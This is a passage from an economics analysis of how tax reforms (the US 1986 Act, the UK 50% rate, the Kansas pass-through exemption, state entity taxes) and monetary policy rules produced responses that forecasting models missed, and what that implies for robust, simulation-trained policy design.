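where $O(t)$ is what the same people pay in other taxes, and a full account would add up later years as well. Kopczuk regards poor tracking of income between different taxes as the biggest weakness of research on the elasticity.

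The elasticity also has to stay the same when the law changes, and there is evidence that it does not. In 2002, Kopczuk and the economist Joel Slemrod published a model in which the government partly chooses the elasticity. People respond to a higher rate by moving towards whatever the law leaves untaxed. They respond more when the law allows many deductions or evasion is easy, so the government can lower the elasticity by broadening the *tax base* (the range of income that the tax covers) or enforcing the law more strictly. In the simplest version of the model, the elasticity equals the share of spending that people can deduct.

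Kopczuk (2003), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, tested the idea on American tax returns from the years around the two large reforms of the 1980s. For married couples he estimated

$$\varepsilon = 0.086 + 0.942\,\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of income that escapes tax through deductions and similar rules. Couples with no deductions barely respond at all, since 0.086 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 1985 the average $\gamma$ was 0.120, which gives an elasticity of 0.199. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many deductions, and by 1988 the average had fallen to 0.073 and the elasticity to 0.155. The estimates for single people were too erratic to use, and no single reform was enough to pin down the effect.

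A designer that had allowed for elasticities between 0.1 and 0.3, based on the 1985 returns, would still have been right in 1988. But the formula gives an elasticity of 0.557 for a law that lets couples deduct half of their income. So a designer that changes the deductions as well as the rate also changes the elasticity it took as given, much as Lucas warned.

### American business income after 1986

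The 1986 Act cut the top tax rate on individuals from 50% to 28% and the top rate on corporations from 46% to 34%. It also removed tax breaks for business investment, and forecasters expected corporate taxes to bring in about $120 billion more over five years. Poterba (1992), in *Why Didn't the Tax Reform Act of 1986 Raise Corporate Taxes?*, compares the forecasts with actual receipts. In early 1987 the Congressional Budget Office predicted corporate receipts of $138 billion for 1990. Actual receipts were $94 billion, lower even than the $112 billion the office had predicted before the reform passed.

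Part of the gap came from owners who changed how their firms paid tax. An ordinary American corporation, called a C corporation, pays corporate tax, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. Many smaller corporations can choose to become S corporations, which generally pay no tax themselves and *pass through* their profits to the owners' personal tax returns. The reform made the top personal rate lower than the top corporate rate, so profitable firms had a reason to switch. Wittman and Gill, in *S Corporation Elections After the Tax Reform Act of 1986*, counted 144,367 corporations that switched for 1987. According to Poterba, the income of S corporations rose from 5% of C corporations' income in 1986 to 13% in 1987 and a projected 18% in 1990. If C corporations had reported all of that income, corporate tax receipts in 1990 would have been about 13% higher.

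Poterba nevertheless attributes most of the shortfall to low profits, which came to 5.5% of national output in 1990 instead of the predicted 7.2%. Profits were low partly because of how corporations behaved. They bought back shares and borrowed more, and they can deduct interest but not dividends. He calculates that they would have paid $42 billion more in tax between 1987 and 1991 if they had kept their borrowing at its 1986 level relative to earnings. The switch to S status probably reduced total federal revenue by much less than it reduced corporate tax revenue, because the owners paid personal tax on the same profits.

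An elasticity fitted to personal tax returns would give a badly wrong estimate of how this response affects total revenue. Suppose an owner moves 100 of profit from a corporation that pays 34% to her own return, where she pays 28%. Personal tax rises by 28 and corporate tax falls by 34, so the government loses 6, plus any tax it would have collected on dividends. From personal returns alone, it would look as if the tax cut had made her earn more. Raising the elasticity would fit those returns better but make the forecast of total revenue worse.

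S corporations had existed since 1957, so switching to one was not a new option. In *Taxes and the Choice of Organizational Form*, MacKie-Mason and Gordon (1991) used records from 1959 to 1986 to estimate how strongly tax rates affect the choice between corporate and noncorporate form. They found that a 10-point cut in the tax rate on noncorporate income moves about 5% of gains and losses, and at most 0.5% of assets. These effects were so small that they doubted such switching mattered economically.

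The 1986 reform lowered the top personal rate by 10 points relative to the top corporate rate. By Poterba's figures, S corporations' share of the combined income of S and C corporations then rose by about 10 percentage points in four years. The comparison is rough, because many owners did not face the top rates and the reform changed other rules too. Still, a model that included switching to S corporation status and relied on the old records would have predicted the right direction and perhaps half the size of the shift.

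Over a longer period the same model would have missed more. Kopczuk and Zwick (2020) show in *Business Incomes at the Top* that C corporations' share of American business income fell from at least 90% in the late 1970s to about 40% by 2012. Later changes in the law contributed by allowing S corporations more shareholders and making it easier for partnerships to limit their owners' liability. Nobody who built a model in 1986 could have known which legal forms the states would make widely available in the 1990s.

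### Income brought forward in the UK

In its 2009 Budget, the British government announced that from April 2010 it would tax income above £150,000 at 50% instead of 40%. According to *The additional rate of income tax*, a review by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official budget forecaster, the government forecast in March 2010 that the higher rate would raise £7.5 billion in 2012–13 if nobody changed their behaviour. To account for changes in behaviour, the government assumed an elasticity of 0.35, which reduced the forecast by £4.9 billion to £2.6 billion.

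People with high incomes then brought at least £16 billion of income forward into 2009–10 to pay 40% tax on it. The forecast had not included this shift, which cost the Treasury a one-off sum of about £1 billion. The lasting response was also stronger than expected. The OBR adopted an elasticity of 0.45 and put the annual yield at £0.6 billion, compared with £2.7 billion in the June 2010 forecast.

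On these figures, the wrong parameter did more damage than the missing action, accounting for about £2 billion a year. Mike Brewer, Emmanuel Saez and Andrew Shephard had already estimated the elasticity for the top 1% of British earners at 0.46, using tax changes from the 1960s to the 1980s. A designer who trained a policy on every value from 0.35 to 0.46 would have covered the OBR's later estimate, so varying the parameter would have helped here.

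Later work makes that estimate less secure. Browne and Phillips (2017), in *Updating and critiquing HMRC's analysis of the UK's 50% top marginal rate*, repeated the tax authority's calculation with fuller data. They obtained an elasticity of 0.31 from the first year of the new rate and 0.83 from the second. The elasticity depends heavily on which years' income people are assumed to have brought forward. The tax authority estimated that top incomes were about £18 billion higher in 2009–10 than they would have been without the reform, and about £21 billion lower in 2010–11. The lasting response accounts for about £8 billion of the 2010–11 fall if 70% of the £18 billion came out of that year, but about £13 billion if only 45% did.

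When Browne and Phillips used the lower share, their elasticities rose to 0.58 and 0.95, high enough that the 50% rate would have reduced tax revenue. An action that a model leaves out can therefore also distort the estimates of the parameters it contains. However, the statistical errors are so large that the elasticity estimates do not differ reliably from one another, or even from zero.

Like the AI Economist's workers, these taxpayers moved income between years, which no single-year model can represent, whatever its elasticity. But forecasters could have found precedents in the record, since Browne and Phillips point to similar responses in the United States in the early 1990s.

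The government learned quickly, and when it decided to cut the rate to 45% from April 2013, it assumed in its forecast that people would delay about £6.25 billion of income until after the cut. *The impact of forestalling on income tax receipts*, published by the OBR, later confirmed that high earners had delayed income.

### The Kansas exemption

In May 2012 Governor Sam Brownback of Kansas signed a law that ended the state's income tax on pass-through business income but kept the tax on wages. No other state with a broad income tax had such an exemption, according to *Proposed Kansas Tax Break for "Pass-Through" Profits Is Poorly Targeted*, a critique the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wrote before the law passed.

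The exemption encouraged people to start or expand businesses, and Brownback predicted that the resulting growth would cover the lost revenue. The exemption also encouraged people to relabel income they already earned, as DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2019) note in *The impact of state taxes on pass-through businesses*. A witness for the Tax Foundation (2017), a tax policy research group, told the state's legislators that under such a law an employee could simply ask to become an independent contractor, do the same job and pay no state income tax.

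In *Pass-Through Entity Responses to Preferential Tax Rates*, DeBacker, Goodman and colleagues (2018) used federal tax returns to compare partnerships and S corporations in Kansas with a weighted mix of those elsewhere. They found no effect on measures of real activity such as gross receipts.

The amount of relabelling is harder to establish. Tax Foundation's *Kansas May Drop Pass-Through Exclusion After Revenue Projections Miss Mark Again* put the unexpected loss of revenue at $200 million a year, but part of that loss came from 53,000 farmers whom the state had not counted at first. Most of them presumably qualified without changing anything they did, so their part of the loss reflects a mistake about whom the policy covered, which better records would have prevented. Tax Foundation's *Testimony* concludes that few people reported business income for the first time, but those who already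 had some reported more, and people registered new businesses at a brisk rate.

A wider range of elasticities would not have covered the relabelling of income. If simulated people can choose only how much business to do, a high elasticity means that exempting business income produces more business. Kansas seems to have got more reported business income without more business. But a designer could have included relabelling, because owners had moved income between taxes on a large scale after 1986. Kansas was also slow to react, and its legislators were still hearing testimony in January 2017 about whether to keep the exemption.

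### A channel that state governments built

Most Americans pay income tax to both the federal government and a state. Those who itemise deductions can subtract state and local taxes from their federally taxable income. A 2017 federal law capped this deduction at $10,000 a year. At first, the cap also applied to owners of pass-through businesses, because they paid state tax on their profits through their personal returns.

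States responded by moving the tax from the owner to the business. Under a *pass-through entity tax*, a partnership or S corporation pays the state tax on its profits and deducts it as a business expense. The state typically gives the owners credit for what the business paid. Suppose a partner's share of the profit is $1 million and the state's tax rate is 6%. She can deduct only $10,000 of the $60,000 tax if she pays it herself, but the full amount comes off her federal taxable income if the partnership pays. At the top federal rate of 37%, the extra $50,000 deduction saves her $18,500, and the state collects as much as before. Any forecast of the cap's revenue based on unchanged state laws would have been too high by the total of these savings.

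Another early workaround relied on charitable contributions, but only the entity tax survived, according to Bloink and Byrnes's *SALT Cap PTET Workaround* (2025). The IRS, the federal tax authority, accepted entity taxes in a 2020 notice, and by 2025 thirty-six states had them. A bill in the House of Representatives would have denied the workaround to law firms, accountants, medical practices and some other service businesses, according to Walczak's *Senate Softens Blow for Pass-Throughs Using Current SALT Workarounds*. The final law did not restrict the workaround, as Venable's *SALT Alert* (2025) reports.

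That law raised the cap to $40,400 for 2026, but not for the highest earners. For married couples who file jointly, the cap shrinks by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $505,000, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *PTET Election Under The OBBBA*. It falls to $10,000 at an income of about $606,000, and above that level the entity tax remains as useful as before. In 2030 the cap returns to $10,000 for everyone. Use of the entity tax is still spreading. Maine and Washington adopted one in the spring of 2026, and Illinois, Utah and Virginia have made theirs permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Two States Enact New SALT Cap Workarounds, Six Extend Programs* (2026). The number of states measures how far the response has spread, but not how much federal revenue it costs.

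Not everyone regards this as avoidance. Melanie Lauridsen of the American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' association, argues that Congress never meant to limit partnerships in this way, as Leddy reports in *SALT Cap Workaround for Pass-Through Entities in Precarious Position*. Even so, the response was largely new, because most owners could not have chosen it in 2017. It depended on laws their states had not yet passed.

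The legal components were familiar, since businesses already deducted taxes they paid. But a simulation in which only households and firms respond has no player that can combine those components into a new law. Programs that search for tax schemes would also miss this response if they looked only for transactions under existing laws. A designer could have foreseen that states would want to protect their residents from the cap, but a model of that response would have to include state governments that can pass new laws.

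### Which models would have covered the responses

The UK reform produced two responses that need different treatment, so the four reforms give five cases:

| Reform | Response | Would a wider range of elasticities have covered it? | Was the action known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1986 | Firms switched to S status | No | Yes, since 1957 |
| UK, 2010 | High earners reported less income in later years | Probably | Yes |
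| UK, 2010 | High earners brought income forward | No | Yes |
| Kansas, 2012 | People relabelled income as business income | No | Yes |
| US, 2017 | States created entity taxes | No | No, though its legal components were |

Widening the range of elasticities would have dealt with one response, and adding a known action to the model would have dealt with three more. A designer with limited time would therefore have gained more by adding actions than by widening the range. Worst-case training can then allow for uncertainty about the costs of those actions, as in the flat-tax example.

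But it is much easier to tell in hindsight which known action mattered. Kopczuk and Zwick list some of the ways a firm's owner can take its profits: as a bonus, a dividend, interest on a loan to the firm, club memberships and travel, or payments into a retirement account or life insurance. Surveys from the late 1970s suggested that perks alone might make up 20–30% of managers' pay. To cover every known action, a designer would need to include all of these and estimate how readily people switch between them.

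### Foreseen channels and uneventful reforms

Specialists foresaw many of the channels people went on to use. Soon after the 1986 reform, the law professor Zolt argued that it might affect how businesses organised and financed themselves, and Poterba's figures later supported both points. The records available in 1986 also contained warning signs. *Are "Real" Responses to Taxes Simply Income Shifting* found that a substantial amount of income had moved between corporate and personal taxes since 1965 as their relative rates changed.

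Forecasters can also prepare for a response that hardly happens. The 2017 law that capped the state tax deduction also cut the corporate tax rate, which gave some pass-through businesses a reason to become C corporations. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projecting the Mass Conversion from Pass-Through Entities to C-Corporations* included such switching in its estimates. But C corporations' share of business tax returns fell from 4.4% in 2016 to 3.8% in 2020, according to the Tax Foundation. These figures count returns rather than income, and much of the fall came from growth in the number of sole proprietors, but a mass conversion should have raised the share. A worst-case designer who had guarded against a mass conversion would have given up revenue for little benefit.

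Other tax changes produced little response. Kopczuk cites research by Saez that found little reaction to the American tax cuts of the mid-1960s. MacKie-Mason and Gordon's records cover almost three decades in which tax rates changed repeatedly and the measured effect on business form was small. A designer relying on data from those decades would have had good reason to leave the switch to S status out of the model, but the switch became important soon afterwards.

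We cannot tell from the four reforms how often new channels appear, because these reforms are famous partly for provoking large or awkward responses. Economists also prefer to study reforms that change incentives sharply, and Kopczuk calls the 1986 Act the seminal event for research on taxation in that period. They have less reason to study a small rise in a tax rate that brings in roughly what the treasury expected. But the record may also understate the problem, because it omits undetected avoidance.

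A fairer count would start from every tax measure in several years of budgets, with the forecast for each. One group of researchers would write down which responses the forecasting model could represent, and another would then classify what taxpayers did, including cases where nothing unusual happened. Britain would be a good place to try this because the OBR already reviews some of its past forecasts. The count should also weight each response by the revenue it cost, since one new avoidance channel can matter more than many small errors in an elasticity.

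## Changed expectations and the record of monetary policy

Most responses in the tax record were actions, such as setting up a company or moving income to another year. People can also respond to a policy by changing how they form expectations, and the longest record of that comes from monetary policy. Central banks set interest rates to steer inflation and output, and the effect of a given rate depends on what people expect. Economists have never agreed on how people form those expectations, so some test rules for setting interest rates on several rival models.

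### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment. Others found a similar link between unemployment and inflation, which became known as the *Phillips curve*, and many economists thought a government could get lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The link broke down in the 1970s. American unemployment averaged 5.7% in 1963 and 5.8% in 1979, but inflation rose from about 1.3% to 11.3%. Oil prices explain part of the difference. People had also come to expect inflation, so workers asked for larger pay rises and firms raised prices more at any given level of unemployment.

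Modern versions of the curve usually replace unemployment with the *output gap* $y_t$, the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. Two simple versions differ only in how people forecast inflation $\pi$:

$$\text{backward-looking:}\quad \pi_t=\pi_{t-1}+\kappa\,y_t$$

$$\text{forward-looking:}\quad \pi_t=E_t\,\pi_{t+1}+\kappa\,y_t$$

In the backward-looking version, people expect last quarter's inflation to continue. In the forward-looking version, they use everything they know to forecast inflation, including the central bank's plans. The slope $\kappa$ measures how strongly the output gap affects inflation.

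Suppose that inflation is 2% and the central bank announces a mild slump, with output 1% below its sustainable level in quarters 5 to 8. Forward-looking people believe the announcement and trust the bank to have inflation at 2% again from quarter 9. With an invented slope of 0.25, inflation would be:

| Quarter | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 2.00% | 1.75% | 1.50% | 1.25% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
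| Forward-looking | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.25% | 1.50% | 1.75% | 2.00% |

No value of the slope $\kappa$ makes the backward-looking equation produce the forward-looking path. The output gap is zero in the first four quarters, so inflation in the backward-looking equation stays constant whatever the value of $\kappa$, whereas forward-looking firms hold prices down as soon as they hear the announcement. During the slump, inflation falls if firms are backward-looking and rises if they are forward-looking. A switch from one way of forecasting to the other is therefore a structural response for a designer who varies only $\kappa$.

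A designer who has thought of both versions can combine them, with a weight $\mu$ on expected inflation and $1-\mu$ on past inflation, and vary $\mu$ in training. The switch is then a change in the parameter $\mu$. But the wider class of models still leaves out people who forecast in some third way.

### Rules tested on rival models

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, carried out the closest economic test of training on several model classes instead of one. They used a forward-looking model of the American economy, a backward-looking one, and a mixed one in which people look ahead but habits and past inflation also matter. The central bank follows a simple rule,

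$$i_t=\rho\,i_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,\bar\pi_t+a\,\bar\pi_t+b\,y_t,$$

where $i_t$ is the interest rate and $\bar\pi_t$ is average inflation over the past year. The number $\rho$ sets how much of the last interest rate carries over into the new one. The bank's loss adds up the variance of inflation, the variance of the output gap and the variance of changes in the interest rate, with a weight on each.

Levin and Williams tuned the three numbers $\rho$, $a$ and $b$ to one model and then applied the rule in the others. They also tuned them to the average loss across the three models, which corresponds to randomised training, and to the largest of the three losses, which corresponds to worst-case training. The table gives the excess loss over the best possible policy for each model, when the bank cares equally about inflation and output and half as much about steady interest rates:

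| Rule tuned to | Carry-over $\rho$ | Forward-looking economy | Mixed economy | Backward-looking economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
| Mixed model | 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Average of the three | 0.6 | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Worst of the three | 0.9 | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For comparison, they calculate that the actual American loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. They would regard an excess of 25% or even 50% as satisfactory and one well above 100% as unacceptable.

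The rule tuned to the forward-looking model fails because of its high carry-over. With $\rho=1.5$, the bank follows each rise in interest rates with a larger one until inflation and output respond. Forward-looking people expect these increases and cut their spending at once, so the bank never has to make them. Backward-looking people respond only after rates have been high for some time. By then the bank has raised rates too far, and the swings in the economy grow without limit.

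Allowing for uncertain parameters can make this failure more likely. Levin and Williams discuss earlier work by the economist Marc Giannoni, who started from the forward-looking model, allowed for errors in its estimated parameters and found that a robust rule should have even more carry-over. Every such rule destabilises the backward-looking economy. Preparing for parameter errors therefore moved the policy in the wrong direction, whereas in the earlier tax example a wider range of elasticities at least led to a lower tax, which sometimes prevented relabelling by accident. Sims had complained of this sort of narrowness in studies that used robust control.

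The compromise rule tuned to the average works well in all three economies. A central bank that knew which model was true could use the same kind of rule to reduce its excess loss from 26% to 4% in the forward-looking economy, from 15% to 10% in the mixed one and from 12% to 1% in the backward-looking one. The extra loss under the compromise is modest compared with the instability it avoids.

Worst-case training did less well because losses are naturally higher in the mixed economy. Compared with the rule tuned to the average, the worst-case rule reduces the loss there from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises it in the backward-looking economy from 12.7 to 21.5. A designer can avoid this poor trade-off by minimising the largest *excess* loss instead. The largest excess loss under the rule tuned to the average is 26%, so a rule chosen to minimise it would do at least as well.

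No rule works well in all three economies if the bank cares only about inflation and steady interest rates. The best average rule has an excess loss of 127% in the forward-looking economy, 61% in the mixed one and 38% in the backward-looking one. In the two economies where people look ahead, the bank should almost ignore the output gap because it can control inflation through expectations. In the backward-looking economy, it has to respond strongly to the gap because it can affect inflation only by changing output. Adding models to the training set therefore does not guarantee that a robust policy exists.

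Levin and Williams also tested the compromise in five models that they had not used to choose it. With equal weights on inflation and output, the excess losses were 5%, 29%, 48%, 51% and 52%. With no weight on output, they ranged from 56% to 190%. The results with equal weights are encouraging, but all five models contain some forward-looking behaviour, and in all of them policy works mainly through interest rates. Their treatment of expectations also mostly falls between the extremes used in tuning. The test did not include the rules tuned to a single model, so it does not show how much tuning on several models helped.

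The choice of models matters more than their number, as an earlier result shows. Rules with a carry-over of exactly 1 had performed well across a fairly wide range of models, all of which assumed rational expectations (forecasts consistent with the model itself). The economist Thomas Sargent pointed out that this might only reflect how similar the models were, and these rules do typically destabilise the backward-looking economy. Faust (2005), then an economist at the Federal Reserve, argued in *Is Applied Monetary Policy Analysis Hard?* that all models used for monetary policy are grossly deficient and will remain so in the medium term. If he is right, a rule's success across eight of them is little evidence that it can withstand the deficiencies they share.

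### Beliefs close to the central bank's own

Instead of choosing between theories of expectations, a central bank can assume that people forecast roughly as its own model does, and guard against the most damaging small departures. Economists call such beliefs *near-rational*. In symbols, people's expectation of a quantity $X$ is

$$\hat E[X]=E[mX],\qquad m\ge 0,\quad E[m]=1,$$

where $E$ is the bank's own expectation and $m$ raises the probability of some events and lowers that of others. The size of the departure is $E[m\log m]$, the statistical distance that Hansen and Sargent used, but here the bank trusts its model and doubts only that the public shares its forecasts.

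Suppose next year's inflation will be $2+sw$%, where $w$ is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ is how much the central bank lets inflation respond to it. People who wrongly think the shock will average 0.5 expect inflation of 2.5% if $s=1$, but only 2.1% if $s=0.2$. The bank can therefore limit the effect of mistaken beliefs by letting shocks affect inflation less. In a standard forward-looking model, the best simple linear policy does this. It also keeps the same long-run inflation target as under rational expectations, and the bank still gains from committing in advance.

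"Near" excludes many departures. A departure that raises the expected shock by $\delta$ has size $\delta^2/2$, so expecting 2.5% instead of 2% when $s=1$ is a departure of 0.125. Suppose inflation has been 8% for years, the bank adopts a policy that will bring it to 2%, and people still expect 8%. Their departure is 18, or 144 times as large. A bank that guards only against small departures is therefore unprepared for the backward-looking people in Levin and Williams, at least while its policy is new.

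As in Hansen and Sargent's method, people cannot expect events that the bank's model rules out. At $s=0$, inflation is certain to be 2% in the bank's model, so people must expect exactly 2%, even if the bank has never kept such a promise before. The equation linking expectations to prices is also fixed, so firms cannot respond by tying wages to a foreign currency.

### How far past policy changes moved the relationships

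This would matter less if economic relationships changed little when policy changed. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) examines why backward-looking models fitted to US data often seemed stable, even though most estimates show that the US Federal Reserve changed its behaviour around 1980. One estimate cited in the paper is that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987.

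Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead to different degrees, so Lucas's argument certainly applies to them. After 120 quarters he changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the American estimates suggest, then ran the simulations for another 120. He fitted a backward-looking model to the results and applied a standard test for a break, which would give a false alarm about 5% of the time. He ran 5,000 simulations of each case, and the test found a break in 6% of them in the median case and 16% in the highest. When he roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on output, the highest figure was 45%.

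His fitted coefficients also changed little, and when he combined each fitted model with the same policy rule, the economies responded to shocks in much the same way. But small differences in coefficients can matter for a policy that stays in force. In his very forward-looking economy, the fitted weights on past inflation add up to 0.90 under one policy rule and 0.72 under another. If a government permanently held output 1% below its sustainable level, inflation would eventually fall by 2.6 points according to the first fitted equation and by 0.8 according to the second.

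Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that the usual test is too weak. It assumes that the random errors in an equation are equally variable before and after the break, but a change of policy also changes how variable the economy is. They simulated samples of 82 and 61 quarters, similar in length to the American record. In their main case, the central bank at first raises interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation. Borrowing then becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, so expectations of inflation can fulfil themselves. Later the bank responds by 1.5 points and prevents this. The test found a break in the following shares of simulations:

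| Change in the response to inflation | Equation | Usual test | Test allowing for changed variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1.5 | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| 0.4 to 1.5 | Output | 3% | 17% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | Inflation | 10% | 23% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | Output | 6% | 16% |

In American data from 1960 to 2005, the usual test found no break in the equations for inflation and output. The improved test found one in 1981 for inflation and one in 1983 for output, soon after a break in the Federal Reserve's behaviour in 1980. The dates fit Lucas's argument, although other changes in the early 1980s could have contributed.

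The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Rudebusch's method required a stable economy throughout, so where the early policy responses to inflation were below 1, he raised them to 1.1. His simulations therefore leave out the change that Lubik and Surico consider most important, from a rule that lets expectations drift to one that anchors them. In their simulations, that change reduced the persistence of inflation from 0.69 to 0.29. Economic relationships may thus hold up well under moderate policy changes but shift sharply when policy crosses a threshold. A policy designer that searches widely is likely to cross thresholds, and data from one side may not show where they are.

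Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, regard the Lucas critique as an overstatement that held back practical work on policy for about two decades. Rudebusch's results support them for ordinary policy changes, but he cautions that a model that looks stable under past policies may not be suitable for analysing rules outside historical experience.

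Models built on supposedly structural parameters have not proved more stable. In *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) designed stability tests for small models of the kind used in monetary policy, and Rudebusch reports that the tests rejected stability for a very forward-looking model. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez also found drift in price-setting parameters, even though the people in their model knew that parameters drift and took this into account.

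Such drift can arise without any individual changing, because most models represent a whole population by one typical member. Suppose half of all income goes to people with an elasticity of 0.1 and half to people with an elasticity of 1. The average elasticity, weighted by income, is 0.55. If a reform reduces the responsive group's share of income to a quarter, the average falls to 0.325. In a model with one typical taxpayer, the structural parameter would fall by 41%, although nobody's elasticity had changed. Simulating many different people, as the AI Economist does, removes this source of drift if the simulation has the right mix of people.

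### Small changes and past surprises

Economists who use fitted relationships despite Lucas's argument usually defend them only for small policy changes. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call a policy change *modest* if it does not lead people to revise their view of how policy works. Central banks regularly depart a little from their usual behaviour, so people ignore another small departure and the old relationships still apply.

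Whether a departure from expected policy is small depends on how long it lasts as well as its size. Suppose a central bank's quarterly surprises are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and the bank now sets rates 0.25 points higher than expected every quarter. The first surprise is ordinary. After eight quarters the surprises add up to 2 points, and the chance of a total that high is about 1 in 400. By then, people would probably have concluded that the bank had a new rule. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, likewise warns that large, persistent and one-sided surprises may make people revise their beliefs. A designer therefore cannot escape the Lucas critique by splitting a large reform into many small steps in the same direction.

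McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show when past policy surprises can predict the effects of a new rule. Their method uses both surprises about today's interest rate and news about future rates. Wang states that this is justified if policy affects households and firms only through the path of interest rates they expect. A new rule then has the same effect as a set of announcements that produces the same path under the old rule.

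For example, suppose that a rise in oil prices would lead to inflation of 2% under the old rule, with interest rates 1 point above normal. Past announcements that raised expected rates by 1 point reduced inflation by 0.5 points. The bank wants to know what would happen under a new rule that raises rates by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. An announcement of size $n$ leads to inflation of $2-0.5n$ and interest rates of $1+n$, so it imitates the new rule if

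$$1+n=1.5\,(2-0.5n).$$

The solution is $n=1.14$, which gives inflation of 1.43% and interest rates 2.14 points above normal. This calculation needs no theory of how people form expectations, because the effects of past announcements already include people's reactions. In that respect it is better than training on a list of rival theories.

But the method has demanding conditions. A full answer requires evidence on the effects of news about interest rates at every future date, and economists can usually identify only a few kinds of surprise. The economy must also be linear, so that an announcement five times as large has five times the effect. Finally, the rule must change private behaviour only through expected interest rates. If firms reprice more often because a rule permits higher inflation, or tie wages to prices, the effects of past announcements no longer apply.

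In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) compare two ways for a policymaker to use such estimates when they are uncertain. The common approach treats the best estimates as exact. A Bayesian approach averages the loss over all the parameter values that the data make plausible, much as randomised training does. In their simulations, the Bayesian policy had the lower expected loss for at least 95% of those values. The median regret (the extra loss from not knowing the true parameters) was almost 8 times as large under the common approach when policy worked through repeated surprises, and 3 times as large when the central bank announced its policy path in advance.

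They then applied both approaches to the Federal Reserve's choice, at the start of 2006, of interest rates for the next eight quarters. With repeated surprises, both recommended much higher rates than the Federal Reserve set, though the Bayesian path was smoother and more moderate. But both paths required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which makes it less plausible that people would keep being surprised. With an announced path, the Bayesian approach recommended a moderate rise followed by cuts, whereas the recommendation based on best estimates changed shape and sign.

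This is good evidence for averaging over parameters instead of trusting one estimate. The simulations do not test whether averaging protects against structural responses, because every set of parameters belongs to the same kind of linear model.

### Policies far from experience

An optimiser is likely to choose policies outside the range where these methods work, because the largest predicted gains often lie there. In the flat-tax example, small, unexpected tax changes around a rate of 30% would show that each extra percentage point raises revenue by about 0.0066. A straight-line projection from there to a tax of two-thirds predicts revenue of 0.49, but relabelling would limit it to 0.161.

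Training on simulated economies can replace the straight line with a curve, but the curve's shape far from experience then depends on the simulator's assumptions about expectations, as it does in DSGE-Gym. A designer should therefore include rival theories of expectations and not only a range of parameters for one theory. Levin and Williams show that this can prevent a disaster with a moderate loss of performance. Their results also suggest that, before deployment, the designer could usefully tune a policy to each theory separately and test it under the others. If the policies fail badly outside their own theory and no compromise does well, the government has learned that its choice depends on which theory is right, which it cannot settle with its models.

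Limiting how far and how long policy may depart from past practice would add some protection, as long as the designer counts a series of small steps as one large change. But it could also rule out good policies that lie far from past practice. The change in American monetary policy around 1980, for example, was large enough to alter how inflation behaved, and in Lubik and Surico's simulations a similar change made both inflation and output much steadier.

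Tax designers would find it harder than central banks to learn from past surprises. A central bank sets interest rates several times a year, so researchers can study decades of unexpected decisions. Governments change income tax rates less often, usually after a public debate, and frequently alter deductions and other rules at the same time. Few past tax changes therefore show the effect of an unexpected rate change alone, and fewer still show how people respond to news about a rate several years ahead.
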